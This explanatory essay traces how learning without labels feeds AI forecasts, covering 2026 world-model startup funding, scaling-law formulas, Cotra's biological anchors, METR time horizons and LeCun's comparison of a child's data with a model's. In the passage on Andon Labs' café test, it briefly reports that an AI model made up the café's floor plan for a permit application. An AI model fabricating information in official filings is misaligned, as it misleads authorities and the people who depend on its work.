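In 2026 investors put large sums into a related idea, the world model, a system that learns to predict or simulate its surroundings. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. On 10 March 2026 the company announced that it had raised $1.03 billion. It was less than three months old, and investors valued it at $3.5 billion before their investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Jeff Bezos's investment office was among the lead investors, and Nvidia and Samsung also took part, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026).

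LeCun explained at a conference in July that he had left Meta to build world models and that he considers large language models a dead end, according to Dina (2026), *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. His research group at Meta had worked on both, since SiliconANGLE credits him with overseeing the development of the Llama language models. AMI is the clearest financial bet on the argument he made in 2016, but it is a bet on research. Its co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company is still researching and building, and he gave no product plans or timetable, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Okaz in *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*.

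Fei-Fei Li, whose labelled pictures had made AlexNet possible, has also moved into this area. Her company, World Labs, builds models that turn text, images or video into three-dimensional scenes that users can explore. It launched in 2024 with $230 million and raised another $1 billion early in 2026. On 28 September the chip maker AMD agreed to buy it for about $8.2 billion in AMD shares.

| Company | Announced | Reported, not announced |
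|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion raised (March 2026) | |
| World Labs | $1 billion raised (early 2026); sale to AMD for about $8.2 billion in shares (September 2026) | Funding talks at a valuation of about $5 billion (January 2026) |
| Odyssey | $310 million raised at a valuation of $1.45 billion (June 2026) | |
| Emulate | | Talks to raise up to $700 million (September 2026) |

AMD's purchase of World Labs closed on 13 November, three days before AMD announced it. Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026) reports that AMD issued 14,978,322 shares, which the financial site AI Stock Wire valued at about $8.0 billion at that day's price. ABC Money's *AMD Closes $8.2bn World Labs Deal, Hires Fei-Fei Li* (2026) compares the announced price with the $5 billion valuation from January and reports a rise of more than 60% in under a year. That may overstate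 the increase, because the $5 billion may not include the $1 billion that World Labs went on to raise. If it doesn't, the company was worth about $6 billion after the funding round, and the rise was about 37%.

Odyssey raised $310 million at a $1.45 billion valuation (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). Emulate, whose founders worked on DeepMind's world model Genie, was in talks led by Index and Lightspeed to raise $700 million (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). Some researchers appear to be moving in the same direction as investors. Louis Castricato, a computer scientist, had spent nearly eight years on language models when he began to feel that he was reaching a dead end (Associated Press, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical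 AI'*).

Jeff Dean has left Google and raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, a company that aims to speed up scientific research with AI, according to a Financial Times report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

Only some of these investments are bets on learning without labels. AMI's approach descends directly from two label-free methods, I-JEPA and V-JEPA. World Labs has to connect scenes to written descriptions, so it also needs text that people have supplied. AMD's stated reason for buying World Labs had little to do with how its models learn. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said that designing computers for AI requires understanding how models are changing, as IT-Online's *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute* (2026) reports. Li described the sale as a natural extension of the two companies' work on running her models on AMD's processors, according to Reuters' *AMD to acquire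 Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet* (2026).

Chip makers have invested in all three companies that have announced funding. Nvidia and Samsung invested in AMI, AMD invested in World Labs before buying it, and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD joined Amazon in backing Odyssey, as The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026) reports. A chip maker gains from any method that needs many processors, even if another method turns out to be better. Its investment is therefore weaker evidence of confidence in world models than the same amount from an investor who profits only if the models work.

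## What part does learning without labels play in forecasts made today?

Most forecasts of AI progress made in 2026 are about systems built on language models. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large unlabelled collection, so these forecasts depend on learning without labels even when forecasters never mention it. An experiment much like Google's helped extend the idea from images to text.

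### One unit for praise and complaint

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network at OpenAI on 82 million Amazon product reviews. After each byte of a review (usually one character), the network updates its 4,096 units and outputs a probability for every possible next byte. Training took about a month on four graphics processors.

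This is self-supervised learning, with the next character as the answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to what came next, averaged over the text. Suppose a review continues "The quality is", and the next word is "great". A network that ignores the rest of the review might give "great" a probability of 30%, for a loss of −ln 0.30 ≈ 1.20. A network that tracks whether the reviewer sounds pleased might give it 55%, for a loss of 0.60. Training therefore favours features that follow the reviewer's opinion. Radford and colleagues thought this was a likely reason for what they found, though they couldn't explain why so much of the information ended up in one place.

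The team trained a linear probe to sort film reviews into positive and negative. It was right 92.88% of the time using all 4,096 units, and a single unit with a threshold was right 92.30% of the time. Half of the reviews are positive, so this unit removed about 85% of the errors that guessing would produce. Google's face unit removed about half of the errors from always answering "no". The team also tested whether the network used the unit. The network produced praise when they held the unit's value at 1 during text generation, and mostly complaints when they held it at −1. Le and colleagues had no comparable test for their face unit.

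The features did less well on reviews of restaurants and other businesses. Increasing the number of labelled examples 10,000-fold raised the probe's accuracy by only a little over one point, to 95.22%. A simple classifier that counts word sequences did slightly better. Radford and colleagues suggested that product reviews had taught the network little about things like hospitality and atmosphere. They recommended larger networks and more varied text.

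OpenAI followed that advice in its GPT series. It kept the objective of predicting what comes next, but used transformers and much broader collections of text. The first GPT (2018) had about 100 million weights, GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion.

### A line that someone can extend

Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss falls as networks grow. They found that, if developers divide their computing well between the size of the network and the amount of text, the loss follows a power law:

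L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050.

C is the computing used for training, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a whole day.

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing. For that amount, the formula gives a loss of (3.1 × 10⁸ / 3,640)^0.050 ≈ 1.76, compared with 2.22 for a hundredth as much. That increase in computing raises the geometric average probability given to the correct next token (a word or part of a word) from about 11% to 17%. Every further hundredfold increase multiplies the loss by 0.79. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing, because 2^(1/0.05) is 2²⁰.

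In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) extended the trend by two orders of magnitude and found little or no departure from it. They used different text from Kaplan and colleagues, so the exact value of 1.76 matters less than the line staying nearly straight.

This is better evidence for a forecast than a striking unit. Suppose one forecaster trusts the line and gives an 80% chance that the loss will land within 0.05 of 1.76. Another thinks the line could flatten at any point and spreads her probability evenly between 1.76 and 2.22, which gives the same range about an 11% chance. A result in that range favours the first forecaster by a factor of about seven, compared with two for the 2012 paper in the earlier example. The next, larger network can then provide another test. Google's face unit came with no formula for what a larger network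 would do, and when Coates and colleagues built a larger network, its units were less selective.

OpenAI used this kind of extrapolation to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a curve to the losses of networks trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the prediction shortly after the main training run began, and the prediction was highly accurate.

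However, the loss measures how well a network predicts text, and people usually want to forecast what it will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth curve could hide sudden changes in ability. GPT-3's results show that the connection between loss and ability is uneven. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 raised the best score from 68.0% to 76.2% without any examples, and to 86.4% with a few. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had recently pointed to a gain of only 1.5% on that test from doubling a network's size, and argued that more hardware and data were not the way forward. GPT-3 also solved 88.6% of a set of Winograd schemas, which a researcher on Yudkowsky's panel had considered out of reach for two years. But on ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it scored between 34% and 40%, where guessing would give 33%.

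### Too many weights, too little text

Kaplan and colleagues were wrong about how to divide computing power between network size and training text. They recommended that a developer with ten times as much computing power make the network about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Results from DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, suggested a problem. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), smaller networks in the same family fell close to a line on many tests, but Gopher was noticeably off it. Its developers thought that either it needed more training or the trend was failing.

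Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found strong evidence for the first explanation. They trained over 400 networks and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule of step sizes for short and long runs, which made the short ones look worse than they needed to be. The new team fitted

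L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The other terms measure what the network loses by being too small and by having too little text. With their fitted values, Gopher's loss is 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99, so lack of text cost it five times as much as lack of size. They then trained Chinchilla with about the same computing, a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text. The formula gives it 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94 (the total comes from the unrounded terms), and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

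*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that dividing computing better between model size and training data reduces the computing needed by a factor of 1.75 for networks on the scale of GPT-2 and a factor of 4 for much larger ones. This could save a company a lot of money, but ignoring it adds only a small error to curves that cover millionfold ranges.

The further a forecast extrapolates, the more it depends on whether the curve has a floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published results and finds exponents near 0.05 in almost all the fits without a floor. With Hoffmann and colleagues' floor, the exponent for the remaining loss is about 0.154, so a hundredfold increase in computing roughly halves the loss above the floor. The two curves can agree over the range researchers have tested and still diverge beyond it.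 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, accordingly advises using such laws as local empirical models, not as universal theorems.

Kaplan and colleagues calculated from their own formulas that the trend would break down at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, because the text would run short. GPT-3 used more than a third of that amount of compute four months later.

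### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, drew a much broader forecast from GPT-3 in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He argued that once researchers have an architecture that keeps improving with size, they can get increasingly sophisticated behaviour mostly by training larger networks on more data. A network trained to predict text first learns easy regularities such as spelling and grammar. It can then improve its predictions further only by modelling harder things, such as facts, arithmetic and what people in a story want.

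This also explains how a large change in ability can produce only a small change in loss. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a sum, and learning arithmetic raises the network's probability for the right answer from 10% to 90%. The loss on that token falls from 2.30 to 0.11, but the average loss over the whole text falls by only about 0.002.

Events have supported Branwen's general expectation. Larger language models, trained with much the same basic objective, have written working programs and passed professional exams that GPT-3 couldn't. Brown and colleagues wrote in the GPT-3 paper that scaling pure self-supervised prediction would probably hit limits, and they suggested learning goals from people, reinforcement learning and adding images. Developers have since done all three, so the record since 2020 is good evidence for scaling as a strategy but weaker evidence that unlabelled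 text alone would have been enough.

### Forecasting from the brain

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used similar ideas in her 2020 report on "biological anchors" to forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Then she estimated when someone would be able and willing to pay for it, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets.

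The anchors are different ways to make the first estimate. One is the computing a brain does during childhood and early adulthood, which comes to 10²⁴ calculations at 10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Another is all the computing done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, around 10⁴¹ calculations. Cotra gave most weight to anchors between these extremes, which are estimates of the computing needed to train a network that does about as much computing per second as a brain. To estimate how much data such a network would need, she relied largely on the scaling results of Kaplan and colleagues. Training GPT-3 had taken 3.1 × 10²³ calculations, about a third of the lowest anchor. Later models have far exceeded that anchor without transforming the world, so she was right not to give it much weight.

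Her median date was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. Two of her reasons were that she now treated a scaled-up GPT as a separate anchor, and that she thought training on short tasks, such as predicting the next word, might be enough. She said the changes came mostly from further thought and discussion, and less from events.

Later reviews have generally found her forecasts of chips and spending reasonable, and her forecast of algorithmic progress much too slow. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result about every two and a half years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* puts the halving time for language models at about eight months. A thousandfold saving takes about ten halvings, so it would take about 25 years at her rate but less than seven at the paper's. She had little evidence, since the main study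 available in 2020 concerned image recognition. That study found a halving time of 16 months, and she chose a slower rate because researchers can't optimize for a transformative system as directly as for a benchmark.

She also underestimated how quickly the data requirement grows with a network's size. She assumed that it grows with the 0.8 power of size, so that a network 100 times as large would need about 40 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply that it would need 100 times as much, so a brain-sized network would take more compute to train. This error made her forecast too early, but her assumption about algorithms was a larger error in the opposite direction.

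Some critics doubt that one wrong number explains the late date. A forecaster can get almost any answer from a model with so many adjustable assumptions, and may unconsciously stop adjusting them when the answer sounds respectable. This suspicion is hard to test, but Cotra published her assumptions separately, so reviewers could find the bad one and replace it.

### What forecasters extrapolate in 2026

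Many forecasters now start from the tasks AI can do instead of from loss or comparisons with brains. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In its May 2026 update, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and cautioned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

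The horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 in the January table, although METR later lowered some recent values by up to 20%. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project use a doubling time of four to four and a half months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). The horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and would have to double 3.4 times to reach a working month of 167 hours. That would happen in spring 2027 if each doubling took four months, or in early 2028 if each took seven months, roughly the average since 2019.

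A model that succeeds on half of such tasks is still far from able to replace a worker. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in July 2026, Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its horizon, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. He also notes that the people METR times are new to the software they work on. Someone who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time in some cases. If that were true for every task, the horizon would shrink from 16 hours to 1.6, and models would take about 13 months to make up the difference.

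Forecasts today also draw on data about coding inside AI companies. Anthropic says that Claude writes over 80% of its merged code and that each employee ships eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Wiblin points out that code is only part of research and that a shortage of chips could hold back the rest. When Anthropic looked at cases where its researchers had taken a wrong direction, Claude suggested a better one 64% of the time. It did so 20% of the time in cases where the researchers thought they had chosen well.

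Revenue is a poorer guide. Wiblin calculates that Anthropic's revenue, which was $47 billion a year in May, had been growing at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year and bring it level with the world's output in early 2028. He does not expect this to happen. At that pace, revenue would have been near $100 billion by the end of July, but Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that it had passed $65 billion.

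The forecasts that people build from this evidence use very different definitions.

| Forecaster | What would have to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | AI can do tasks that take a person weeks | 2027, if the trend holds |
| Wiblin, July 2026 | AI fully automates AI research and development | "Plausible" in 2028, but perhaps the mid-2030s |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
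| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median 2050 |

The institute's dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) and are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Someone could accept both Wiblin's 2028 and the experts' 2050, since automating the work of an AI company is much easier than beating strong professionals at every desk job.

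None of these measures isolates learning without labels. Developers now train models to predict text, then use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem many times and a program, such as a set of software tests, rewards the successful attempts. This method has contributed a lot to progress in coding, and it needs a way to check answers but no human label for each attempt.

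Reinforcement learning still depends on the earlier stage, in which the network learns to predict text. Suppose a correct program consists of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A network that chose tokens at random would produce it about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts, so it would never earn a reward to learn from. If text prediction has given it an 80% chance of getting each token right, it will succeed about once in 87 attempts. Other programs may also be correct, but far too few to change the conclusion.

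Wiblin's account of Mythos suggests that pretraining still drives progress directly. On Anthropic's internal index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in three months. He attributes the jump to a new pretraining run for a much larger network, rumoured to be about five times the size of its predecessor. Over the next two months, progress returned to its earlier rate. He acknowledges that this is very little data. If he is right, forecasters should expect occasional jumps from larger pretraining runs and steadier gains from reinforcement learning between them.

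### A child's data and a model's data

Yann LeCun, who bet his new company on world models, thinks that text is too narrow a source for human-level intelligence. In 2024 he supported this with a comparison of data. A large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carries ten bytes a second, the child has received

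16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

which is over 50 times as much.

The multiplication is right, but the answer depends heavily on the rate per fibre. In later talks LeCun used one byte a second per fibre, which lowers the child's total to 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. He also updated the model's text to 3 × 10¹³ tokens of three bytes, or 9 × 10¹³ bytes. The two totals are then about equal, whereas the earlier figures favoured the child by a factor of 50. The later figures still support his milder point that a child gets as much data through the eyes in four years as the largest collections of public text contain.

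Neither version shows that the extra bytes make the child intelligent. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment earlier. V-JEPA 2, from LeCun's former laboratory, trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, yet it understands the world less well than a four-year-old does. Its videos were not a child's own view, and it could not act on what it saw, but these differences suggest that the comparison should not be based on the quantity of data.

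Language models have also learned things that LeCun thought text couldn't teach. In a 2022 interview, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. Later language models get this example right. Wiblin similarly observes that the coding systems of late 2025 improved dramatically, although he could see no progress on world models, which critics had considered necessary.

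LeCun can reply that answering a question about a table is easier than clearing the table. Models also remain poor at open-ended work in the real world. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put an AI model in charge of a café in Stockholm. The model hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it made up the café's floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin attributes such failures mainly to a lack of quick, clear feedback to train on. If he is right, a language model could get better at running a café if practice on checkable tasks carries over to messy ones. LeCun's view implies that it would keep making such mistakes until it learned how the world works from something richer than text.

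### Solving mazes by making videos

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, offer evidence that complicates both positions. They gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, and treated the video it produced as the answer. For example, given a maze, the video should show an object moving along the corridors to the exit. Veo 3 could trace edges, outline objects and solve simple visual puzzles, though Google had trained it only to generate videos. The team argued that video models may become general vision systems, as language models became general language systems.

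Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2. If all the mazes were equally hard, 78% within ten attempts would correspond to only about 14% on a single attempt, since 1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78. The single-attempt rate could be higher if some mazes were much easier than others. The improvement is impressive, but it would be much less useful to someone who can't tell which of ten videos is right. Veo 3 still performed worse than specialized systems on established tasks such as edge detection.

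Veo 3 also learned from captions, so its abilities don't come purely from unlabelled video. A language model may also have rewritten the instructions before they reached Veo 3. To check whether this explained the results, the team gave several of the puzzles to a language model alone, and it could not reliably solve them from the picture.

The result supports LeCun's view that models can learn things from video that they don't learn from text. It counts against his view of how they should learn, because Veo 3 generates the pictures themselves, while he favours predicting features, as V-JEPA does. Wiedemer and colleagues gave no date by which video generators would replace specialized vision systems.

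At Davos in January 2025, LeCun said that within three to five years nobody in their right mind would use language models as the central component of an AI system. His prediction can be checked between January 2028 and January 2030, the same period in which Wiblin considers fully automated AI research plausible on present trends. If a system combined a language model with a learned predictor of video, it would be hard to judge whether LeCun was right unless he and his critics had first agreed on what counts as the central component.
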